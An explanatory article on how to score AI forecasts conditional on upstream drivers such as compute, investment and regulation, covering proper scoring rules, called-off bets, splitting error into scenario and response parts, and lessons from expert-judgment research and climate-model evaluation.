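# Scoring AI Forecasts Conditional on Compute, Investment and Other Upstream Drivers

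## Why forecasts of AI depend on forecasts of compute and investment

A forecast about artificial intelligence estimates, usually as a probability or a range, what AI systems will be able to do by some date or how they will affect the economy. It depends on another forecast, which the forecaster may never write down, of how much computing power ("compute"), money and research effort will go into AI in the meantime, and what governments will permit. These are the upstream drivers of AI progress. A conditional forecast states an assumption about one or more of them in advance, as in "if training compute grows at least fourfold a year, the chance of this result is 60 percent". Once the date has passed, anyone can check how the drivers changed and score the forecaster on the forecasts whose assumptions came true.

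A forecast that missed shows why it helps to score AI forecasts conditional on compute and investment. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, asked 339 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave 60 percent for 2040. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

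Giving 60 percent to something that happened is not a bad forecast, but the timing was wrong. The solution came ten months after the panel's results and fourteen years before the end of the period, and an expert who gives 60 percent for a solution by 2040 cannot consistently give more than that for one by 2027. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organization RAND, that a quarter of the panel gave 81 percent and another quarter only 30.

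The number 30 could reflect either of two errors. The doubters may have expected less compute than the world went on to build, which is a scenario error, or they may have foreseen the compute but underrated its effect on AI's ability to do research mathematics, which is a response error.

### The chain from drivers to outcomes

AI development starts with money, which companies spend on chips, buildings, power and researchers. *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research organization Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, puts growth in the cost of training a leading language model at about 3.5-fold a year. The performance of AI chips per dollar grows about 49 percent a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI also reports. The agreement is rough because the periods differ (since 2020 for compute, since 2023 for chip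 prices). Still, most of the growth evidently comes from larger budgets, so a forecaster who misjudges how much investors will spend will misjudge compute too.

AI progress also comes from better algorithms, as researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that recent gains come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One such technique, inference-time scaling, lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Compute therefore affects performance both when a developer trains a model and when someone runs it.

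The chain continues from capabilities to economic effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labor markets or security. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains in American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot requires much less change than reorganizing a factory around one.

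Regulation can affect any step from buying chips to deploying products. Export controls restrict who may buy chips, a licensing law could cap the size of training runs, and local regulators decide whether a finished product can be used in their area. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He is discussing autonomous vehicles, which he expects to spread slowly because companies must deal with regulation city by city.

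AI progress and forecasts of it also affect the drivers they depend on. AI systems help with AI research, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Forecasts attract investment, as Sarma and colleagues observe, and that investment buys compute. A driver is therefore "upstream" only in the sense that a forecaster chooses to treat it as given.

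A forecaster can place a condition at any link in the causal chain. A condition on investment leaves everything further down the chain open, from chip prices to public acceptance. A condition on capability ("if an AI system can do a month-long software project by 2028") removes the technical dispute and leaves only the question of how fast firms would adopt such a system. Conditioning on capability is useful when people appear to disagree but may not. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both could be right, and asking the economist for a forecast conditional on AGI in 2030 would make that clear.

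Many forecasts extend a capability trend over time without first forecasting compute and investment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks an AI completes at a given success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls that the best model measured at the start of the year completed about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks of making her forecasts, she thought they were much too conservative. Extending a trend this way assumes that compute, money and research effort will keep growing roughly as they did while the trend formed. If capability rises faster than the trend, the trend alone can't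 show whether these drivers grew faster or each unit of them began to produce larger gains.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast is an all-things-considered one: it averages over every scenario the forecaster thinks possible. The average is a weighted one, and the weights are the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 70 percent chance that training compute will grow at least fourfold a year through 2028. If it does, she gives an AI milestone a 60 percent chance; if it does not, 20 percent. Her unconditional forecast is then

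0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

Ben gives fast growth only a 30 percent chance, but he expects more from compute. He gives the milestone a 90 percent chance if growth is fast and 30 percent if it is slow. His overall probability for the milestone is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 0.48.

Ada and Ben would enter the same probability in a tournament and receive the same score, although they disagree about how much compute will grow and what effect that will have. But their conditional forecasts differ. If compute grows fourfold and the milestone is not reached, Ada's 60 percent looks only slightly off, while Ben's 90 percent looks bad. Each alternative condition is called a branch. A question can have more than two branches, as long as they do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

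Ada's belief about the effect of compute is a response model, and so is Ben's. Most people's response models are implicit, but some forecasters write theirs down. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures the speed-up that programmers get from AI as a multiple, so that 1 means no gain. It finds that the gain, the part above 1, grows roughly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute (defined below). On that model, every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the gain by about the same factor. Anyone who later learns how much effective compute there was can calculate what the model predicts for that amount.

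### Scoring a probability

Most probability forecasts are graded with one of two formulas. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The panel's 60 percent forecast on a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25 every time.

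The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If that probability was 60 percent, the score is ln 0.6 = −0.51. A perfect score is zero, as with the Brier score, but the logarithmic score has no lower limit. This matters for events that nearly everyone dismissed. A forecaster who gave 1 percent to something that then occurred has a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave 0.01 percent has 1.00, which is hardly any worse. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2.

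Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is negative below *q* and positive above it, so the expected penalty is smallest at *p* = *q*. The logarithmic score has the same property because its expected value, *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is largest at *p* = *q*.

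A score on one question means very little, since an event correctly given a 60 percent chance still fails to happen four times in ten. Scorers therefore average over many questions, but even a poor average doesn't show why the forecasts were wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark results between 2021 and 2023. On tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the results fell in the far right tail of their distributions. The forecasters plainly deserved bad scores, but a score on the benchmark question cannot show whether they had also underestimated compute.

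### Which compute?

A condition about "compute" is useful only if it specifies which kind, because the word covers at least six quantities that grow at different speeds. The growth figures in the table are the latest that Epoch AI had published by November 2026, including in its *Data Insights* series.

| Quantity | What it counts | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Arithmetic operations that go into training a single frontier model | 5× a year since 2020 |
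| Chip sales | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year since 2024 |
| Stock of chips | Computing power of all the AI chips in existence | 2.6× in a year |
| Agentic inference capacity | Capacity to run AI agents, allowing for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed | 4.6× in a year |
| Experiment compute | Computing power that developers use for research and trial runs | No separate figure |
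| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency | Depends on the estimate of efficiency |

On these figures, the condition "compute grows at least fourfold a year" was true for the largest training runs and agentic inference but false for chip sales and the stock of chips. Two careful people could therefore resolve the same question in opposite ways, each citing Epoch AI.

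The quantities also constrain one another. If the largest training run grows fivefold in a year while the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of the world's AI computing power roughly doubles, unless developers train for longer. The share cannot keep doubling indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power probably goes to other users, which leaves some room for the share to grow, but argues that the whole build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. With AI capital spending already close to $1 trillion a year, that would take dramatic economic changes. A forecast that extends the fivefold trend to 2030 is therefore also a forecast about the economy.

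Experiment compute is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Algorithmic progress depends on it because researchers need to test their ideas, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives only one total per company for research, training and inference combined. Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency, comes closest to what forecasters care about, but nobody can measure it directly. If training compute rises fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises fifteenfold, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The training compute figure is usually an outside estimate, and the efficiency figure is even less certain.

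### What the drivers have done lately

In 2023, the computing power added each quarter through chip sales was growing about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Two more years at that pace would have meant a 36-fold increase, but growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, so the two-year increase was only about sixfold. A forecaster who expected the 36-fold increase could have been badly wrong about AI even with a perfect model of how AI responds to compute. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

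Global AI investment reached $581 billion in 2025, up from $253 billion the year before, according to a summary of *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

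It is uncertain how long investors will fund the AI build-out. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than they take in must draw on reserves or raise money, and the build-out then depends on how willing lenders and shareholders are to fund it. Sarma and colleagues list credit tightening as one possible cause of another "AI winter", a period in which research slows.

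The drivers are easier to forecast over short periods. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, which means much of the capacity that will be available in 2028 is already under construction. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Forecasts of compute further ahead depend mainly on forecasts of finance and politics.

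### Who asks for conditional forecasts

Governments are the most obvious users of conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone does little to help them choose what to do. An official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance still does not know whether any policy of hers would change it. They recommend structuring forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines or capabilities would differ under other investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They add that forecasters should work with scenario planners, which seldom happens in government unless senior officials direct it.

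The review's ratings of the evidence give another reason to condition forecasts on compute and investment. It rates trends in compute and capital investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more compute and data) as medium, and specific timeline predictions and economic forecasts as low. These ratings concern the consistency and independence of each signal, not its accuracy. Still, the evidence is better for the upstream drivers than for the outcomes that depend on them, and an unconditional forecast mixes the two. The review is itself conditional, since it largely assumes that investment and scaling will continue and does not develop the alternative in detail.

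Bengio and colleagues used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to show policymakers a range of outcomes. By 2030, they write, progress could slow because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. These futures differ mostly in their drivers. For a reader preparing for a slowdown, knowing to watch for energy bottlenecks is more useful than knowing the slowdown's probability.

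Officials who use conditional forecasts in this way have to distinguish correlation from causation. A conditional probability describes what the forecaster expects to see if the condition holds, which may differ from what the condition would cause. If investment in AI collapses, the most likely reason may be that the systems disappointed their buyers, so a low forecast for capabilities after a collapse partly reflects that disappointment. A government that cut investment by law while the technology was doing well would face a different situation from the one the forecaster had in mind. The question therefore has to specify why the driver takes the value it does, or officials will mistake the forecast for an estimate of a policy's effect.

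## How a conditional forecast is scored

### The called-off bet

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 60 percent chance if training compute grows at least fourfold a year, but compute only doubles each year. Whether or not the milestone arrives, the result is little evidence about the 60 percent, because that forecast assumed faster compute growth. The standard solution, which comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, is to treat the forecast as a bet that is canceled if the condition fails. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it.

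Ada, for example, gave a milestone 60 percent if compute grew that fast, and thought such growth 70 percent likely. Suppose she pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the milestone arrives. If compute grows more slowly, the seller refunds her 60 cents, whatever happens to the milestone. By her own beliefs she has a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of gaining 40 cents, a 28 percent chance of losing 60 cents and a 30 percent chance of getting her money back. Her expected gain in cents is

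0.42 × 40 − 0.28 × 60 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.

Her fair price is therefore 60 cents. It would still be 60 cents if she thought fast growth was only 10 percent likely, because her chances of winning and losing would shrink in the same proportion. The price depends only on how likely she thinks the milestone is if compute grows fast.

De Finetti extended the idea to logic. *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) describes his 1936 proposal that a statement of the form "if the condition holds, the outcome follows" has three possible values. It is true if both occur, false if the condition occurs without the outcome, and "null" or "void" if the condition does not occur. Forecasters still call a conditional forecast void when its condition fails.

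Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, give the matching formula for scores. Let *H* be 1 if the condition occurs and 0 if it does not, let *X* be the outcome, also 1 or 0, and let *p* be the conditional forecast. The penalty is

*H* × (*X* − *p*)²,

which is the ordinary Brier score if the condition occurs and nothing if it fails. De Finetti proved that the bets and the scores call for the same numbers. Someone who wants to avoid both a set of bets that loses money in every case and a set of forecasts that some rival set would beat in every case must use one set of probabilities for both.

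A perfect forecast also receives a penalty of zero, so the tournament organizer has to leave void forecasts out of the average instead of counting them as zeros. Otherwise a forecaster could improve her average by answering questions whose conditions will never occur. It also helps to ask about both branches, as the forecasting site Metaculus does. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes two questions about the same outcome, one if a condition resolves yes and one if it resolves no.

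### Why the rule stays proper

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Cancelling the forecast when the condition fails does not change this. Call the forecaster's probability for the condition *h*, and her belief about the outcome given the condition *q*. If she reports *p*, her expected Brier penalty is

(1 − *h*) × 0 + *h* × [*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²].

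The bracket is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is smallest at *p* = *q*. Multiplying it by *h* flattens the curve without moving its lowest point, so she still does best by reporting *q*. The expected logarithmic score is likewise *h* times its usual value and still peaks at *q*. Doubting that the condition will hold therefore gives her no reason to adjust her conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves this for every proper scoring rule, with any number of branches.

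The factor *h* does affect the penalty for an inaccurate forecast. The bracket equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where the second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid. The expected penalty for reporting the wrong number is therefore *h*(*p* − *q*)². An error of 20 percentage points adds an average penalty of 0.028 on a branch with a 70 percent chance of occurring, but only 0.0008 on a branch with a 2 percent chance. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it on the likely branch.

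Schervish and colleagues and Boeken and colleagues both point out that when *h* is zero, the forecaster has no incentive to give any particular answer. She expects the same score whether she says 1 percent or 99 percent. This matters for AI because governments often ask about unlikely branches, such as a worldwide pause in training or a sudden collapse of investment. Forecasters may still answer thoughtfully on those branches, but the scoring gives them hardly any reason to do so.

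One remedy is to divide each score by the probability of the branch that occurred. A score on a 2 percent branch would then be multiplied by fifty, which restores the full expected penalty for an error. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed this in 2011, and Boeken and colleagues show that it keeps the scoring rule proper if the organizer knows the probabilities. An organizer who assigns conditions by lottery knows them, but nobody knows the probability that the world's training compute will grow tenfold next year. The weighting would also make a forecaster's whole record depend on one or two rare events.

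### When forecasts influence the condition

The argument that cancelling is harmless assumes that the forecast does not affect which branch occurs. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker takes whichever of two actions the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. The forecaster knows that the chances are 50 percent and 25 percent. If she reports these chances, the decision-maker takes the better action, and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25, because a 50 percent chance is the hardest to predict. If she instead lowers only the better action's forecast to 20 percent, the decision-maker takes the worse one, the false forecast is voided without being checked, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

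Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecast can influence the condition in any way, no ordinary scoring rule reliably makes honest forecasting the best strategy. One way around this is to score only the forecaster's avoidable error, after estimating from repeated outcomes how unpredictable each branch was. Their estimate needs at least two outcomes in every branch that occurs, but a question about the world's compute in 2028 will produce only one. The risk of dishonest forecasts is small in a tournament with hundreds of participants, since no single entry changes how many data centers get built. It becomes significant when a ministry asks a small panel which of two research programs to fund and then follows the answer.

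Forecasts can also make themselves wrong by changing behavior, and conditional forecasts help in these cases. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50 percent, and assume that distancing always works. A high forecast then prevents the cases and a low one allows them, so every unconditional forecast performs poorly. Forecasting many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the policymakers do. An AI forecast that prompts regulation has the same problem, and conditioning on the regulation solves it as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the regulation.

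### Splitting the logarithmic score

A called-off score grades what a forecaster believes about the outcome given the driver. Her belief about the driver needs its own grade, and with logarithmic scores the two add up exactly. Let *x* be the driver value that occurred and *y* the outcome. The probability that a forecaster gave to the pair is the probability of the driver value times the probability of the outcome given that value:

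*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*|*x*).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

ln *p*(*x*, *y*) = ln *p*(*x*) + ln *p*(*y*|*x*).

The left side is the score of the joint forecast. The right side is the sum of a driver score, ln *p*(*x*), which measures how well the forecaster anticipated compute, investment or regulation, and a response score, ln *p*(*y*|*x*), which measures how well she judged their effect. The rule extends to any number of variables. With investment, compute and a capability, the joint score is the sum of the score for investment, the score for compute given investment, and the score for the capability given both.

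Two forecasters, Carla and David, show why the split is useful. Carla doubts that compute will be high but thinks success is likely if it is. David is confident that compute will be high but gives success a much lower chance in that case. High compute and success both occur.

| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high compute | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of success if compute is high | 0.8 | 0.35 |
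| Probability of success if compute is low | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unconditional probability of success | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Score of the unconditional forecast | −1.14 | −1.20 |
| Driver score | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Response score | −0.22 | −1.05 |
| Joint score (driver plus response) | −1.83 | −1.27 |

Carla's unconditional forecast is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and David's is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.30. A tournament that asked only about success would have scored them almost equally, with Carla slightly ahead. Their separate scores differ widely, because Carla lost nearly all her points on her forecast of compute and David lost nearly all of his on his forecast of its effect. Carla is therefore the better forecaster to consult about what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring, and David about how likely that increase is.

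The score of the unconditional forecast, ln *p*(*y*), does not split this way, because *p*(*y*) is a sum over scenarios and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Half of Carla's 0.32 came from the possibility of success with low compute, which did not happen, but the plain score still counts it in full. The joint score counts only the 0.16 she assigned to high compute and success together, against David's 0.28, so it reverses their order. The gap between a forecaster's plain score and joint score is −ln *p*(*x*|*y*), where *p*(*x*|*y*) is the probability she would have given to high compute if told only that the milestone had been reached. That probability is 50 percent for Carla and 93 percent for David.

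Brier scores do not add up this way either. Carla's Brier penalties are 0.64 for compute and 0.04 for success given high compute, which sum to 0.68, but the penalty on her joint forecast of 0.16 is 0.84², or about 0.71. An organizer can still report Brier scores for drivers and responses side by side, but their sum is not the score of the whole forecast.

This one result does not show that David's response model was poor. If he was right that high compute gave a 35 percent chance of success, success would still have come about one time in three. Had the milestone not arrived, David's response score would have been ln 0.65 = −0.43 and Carla's ln 0.2 = −1.61, and Carla would have seemed to misunderstand AI. The same holds for the driver scores, since events with a 20 percent chance happen regularly. Splitting the score shows where each forecaster gained or lost points on this question, but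 judging their skill at either part would take many such questions.

Wide branches can also distort scores. If "high compute" means growth of at least fourfold a year, the branch includes both fourfold and tenfold growth. A forecaster who pictured about fourfold growth will have given too low a chance of success if growth was tenfold, even with a perfect response model. Her response score then includes part of her scenario error. Narrower branches reduce this problem but leave more forecasts void.

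### Splitting a numerical miss

Many AI forecasts are numbers, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon, and their drivers are numbers too. No branches are necessary if the forecaster has written down a response model, here a function *f* that gives the expected outcome for any value of the driver. Write *x*_forecast for the value the forecaster expected, *x*_real for the realized value and *y* for the outcome. Her forecast was *f*(*x*_forecast), so her miss is *y* − *f*(*x*_forecast). Adding and subtracting *f*(*x*_real), the number her model would have produced with the right input, changes nothing in the total and gives

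*y* − *f*(*x*_forecast) = [*y* − *f*(*x*_real)] + [*f*(*x*_real) − *f*(*x*_forecast)].

The first bracket is the response error and the second is the scenario error. A positive number means that reality came out higher.

In a hypothetical example, the best system now scores 40 on a benchmark. A forecaster expects effective compute to grow by one order of magnitude (OOM) by the target date and each OOM to add 10 points, so she forecasts 50. Compute grows by two OOMs and the score reaches 55, so her total error is 55 − 50 = +5. With the right compute, her model would have given 40 + 10 × 2 = 60, so the scenario error is 60 − 50 = +10 and the response error is 55 − 60 = −5. Her forecast was too low because she underestimated compute growth, even though she overestimated the gain per OOM, which was 7.5 points rather than 10.

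A forecaster who expected 10 points of progress, got 15, and saw only the +5 error could easily conclude that compute has a larger effect than she had thought and raise her estimate to 15 points per OOM, when she should lower it. She would then forecast a score of 85 after another two OOMs from 55, while the observed rate would give 70. The scenario and response errors can also cancel. If the benchmark score had been 50, her forecast would have looked perfect despite a scenario error of +10 and a response error of −10.

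The split depends on the response model *f* that the forecaster wrote down, because it values the extra OOM at the 10 points she expected. If the extra OOM is instead valued at the 7.5 points it actually added, the scenario error is 7.5 and the response error is −2.5, which also sum to 5. Both versions are consistent, but the one with *f* uses only quantities that are on record. The alternative requires knowing what the benchmark score would have been with one OOM, which nobody observed.

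Response error is whatever error remains after the model is given the correct compute. It includes the effects of a wrong slope, drivers the model leaves out, such as the number of researchers, and noise in the benchmark. It also depends on how the driver is measured. If effective compute had really grown by 1.5 OOMs instead of 2, the model would have given 55, the score that occurred, and the response error would be zero. Half an OOM is a factor of about three, and estimates of effective compute could be off by that much. Two analysts with different estimates could then disagree about whether the forecaster misjudged how AI responds to compute, even if they agree on her forecast, her model and the benchmark result.

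### Conditional forecasts are not estimates of effects

A conditional forecast can differ greatly from an estimate of what the condition would cause. For example, in its post *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes asking Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave about 62 percent if the United States passed a legislative pause on frontier training before the end of 2026, and about 8 percent if it did not.

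If this were a causal effect, a pause would make a disaster nearly eight times as likely. But the model's explanation, which came with a 1.5 percent chance of such a law, was that Congress and the administration would turn around so quickly only after a shock that would probably have involved the damage. As a conditional forecast, 62 percent may be reasonable, but FutureSearch calls it worse than useless to a policymaker deciding whether to support the law. Scoring would also give little incentive to avoid errors in this forecast, because with a 1.5 percent chance that the law passes, an error of 40 points adds only 0.0024 to the average penalty.

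Forecasters met the same problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, consider a pair of questions about the American death toll, one if the government mandates face masks for at least three months and one if it does not. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because a government is most likely to impose one when the epidemic is severe. *Assessing the Causal Impact of COVID-19 Related Policies on Outbreak Dynamics* (2021), which uses data from American counties, notes that counties with worse outbreaks may adopt mask rules earlier, so a careless analysis could conclude that masks cause cases.

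In AI, this problem arises with investment as much as with laws, because investors put more money into a technology that is visibly improving. Suppose compute has no effect on a milestone, which depends instead on whether researchers find a better algorithm. There is a 50 percent chance that they find it. The milestone has an 80 percent chance of being reached if they do and a 20 percent chance if they don't. The algorithm also attracts money, so a compute boom follows 80 percent of the time if it is found and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. The chance of the milestone given a boom is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and without a boom it is 0.32. Perfectly accurate conditional forecasts would therefore differ by 36 points even though compute has no effect. A forecaster who understood this and answered 50 percent to both questions, because she took them to be about the effect of compute,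 would get a worse expected score than one who answered 68 and 32.

The same feedback blurs the numerical split. In the benchmark example, a new training method might have both raised the score and persuaded investors to pay for the second OOM. The calculation would still attribute +10 to the scenario, even though some of the added compute resulted from progress the forecaster failed to foresee.

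Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, with everything else held equal in the short run, and comparing the answer with a forecast in which nobody intervenes. Forecasters then don't have to consider how the policy might come about. But the government usually doesn't impose the policy immediately, so the question has no outcome to score against. Karger and colleagues instead score the answers against the forecasts of another group of good forecasters, a method they call reciprocal scoring. Questions that can be checked against an outcome measure correlation and usually don't isolate a policy's effect.

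FutureSearch believes that a conditional forecast can stand in for a causal one if a particular person makes the decision, gives the forecaster the context, decides soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A foundation considering a grant application meets all four conditions. FutureSearch says the approach rests on practice, not theory. It offers little help with the world's AI compute, which depends on decisions that many companies and governments make over several years and can mostly reverse.

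More careful wording can remove part of the confusion in questions meant to be scored. An organizer can condition on compute at the end of 2027 and ask about capabilities at the end of 2028, so that the later capability gains can't affect the condition. Common causes remain, since a breakthrough in 2026 could raise both compute and capabilities. The organizer can also split a branch by its cause, asking separately about a pause law that follows a major AI accident and one that does not. These changes bring the forecasts closer to what a policymaker needs, but each addition to a condition makes it less likely to be met, so more forecasts become void.

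### Does a wrong scenario excuse the forecaster?

One view is that a forecaster whose prediction failed because compute grew faster than expected cannot defend it by saying that the analysis was right and only the input was wrong. An unconditional forecast already contains a judgment about compute, and foreseeing compute is part of the skill. A school district that planned for slow AI progress because an expert predicted it is no better off for learning that the expert was wrong about data centers and right about algorithms. The excuse is also too easy to make, because something upstream nearly always turns out differently from what the forecaster assumed.

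The psychologist Philip Tetlock documented how experts use such excuses. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from political and economic experts over almost 20 years, most often asking them to divide their confidence among three possible outcomes. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) examined how experts responded when events seemed to confirm or refute their conditional forecasts. Those who had been wrong found many ways to keep their beliefs. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists some of the defenses in the 2005 book, including that the expert was only wrong about the timing, was almost right, or had bad luck. Other experts said that the conditions of their forecast had never been fully met, or that an outside shock had upset an otherwise sound analysis. Experts who had predicted in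 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian, for example, often pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded.

Tetlock accepted that these defenses could be true, since a coup can come close to succeeding and a shock can upset a good analysis. He was suspicious of them because the experts most attached to their theories relied on them most, and those who relied on them changed their minds least.

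He was able to measure this because he had asked some experts in advance how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was. Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in her view, gives an event a 20 percent chance if she is right, and a 60 percent chance if her rivals are. The event happens. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to

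(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57,

a drop of 23 points. Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment* give the results for two styles of thinking. Experts whom Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, moved about 59 percent of the amount that their earlier answers required. The hedgehogs, who see the world through one big idea, moved only 19 percent. In this example a typical fox would end up near 66 percent confident and a typical hedgehog near 76.

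Those who hold the opposing view accept all of this but argue that a conditional forecast recorded beforehand is not an excuse. Tetlock's experts chose their explanations after they knew what had happened, so they could pick ones that excused their errors. A forecaster who has written down 35 percent for success under high compute is scored on that number if high compute occurs, even if it makes her look worse. In the benchmark example it did, because the conditional forecast revealed that a forecast that was too low also rested on a response model that was too steep. A conditional forecast can also show that a correct forecast was lucky, which no expert volunteers. Tetlock could calculate how far the experts should have changed their minds only because they had committed to conditional probabilities in advance.

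This answer is convincing if the record is complete. Someone who publishes only "if investors keep paying, AI will do this by 2030" has not said how likely investors are to keep paying, and the forecast is void if they stop. Commentators who issue many such forecasts can also draw attention afterwards to the ones whose conditions came true and whose predictions did well. A complete record gives a probability for every branch, a forecast within each, and a named source for determining which branch occurred. If the source isn't fixed in advance, the forecaster could pick whichever measure of compute suits her and argue that the condition was never met.

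With such a record, the wrong scenario still counts against Carla but doesn't hide the rest of her performance. Her driver score is −1.61, and her joint score is worse than David's. An official who can influence the supply of chips and wants to know how capabilities respond to it has good reason to look at her response score first. The school district has no control over compute, so it needs someone who forecasts both the drivers and the response well.

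## How climate science, energy, traffic and economic forecasting score against realized inputs

### Climate models

Climate forecasts can be wrong because they assume the wrong greenhouse gas levels (scenario error) or because they miscalculate the warming those levels cause (response error). Climate scientists have separated the two errors in forecasts dating back to 1970. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that some old projections assumed a carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million for 2020. The real figure was about 414, so those projections would have predicted too much warming even with perfect physics.

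The driver in these studies is radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square meter. Greenhouse gases raise it, and reflective particles in the air lower it. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) found 14 projections in 11 early papers that gave both a temperature projection and the forcing it was based on. They added one from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They tested all 17 from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner.

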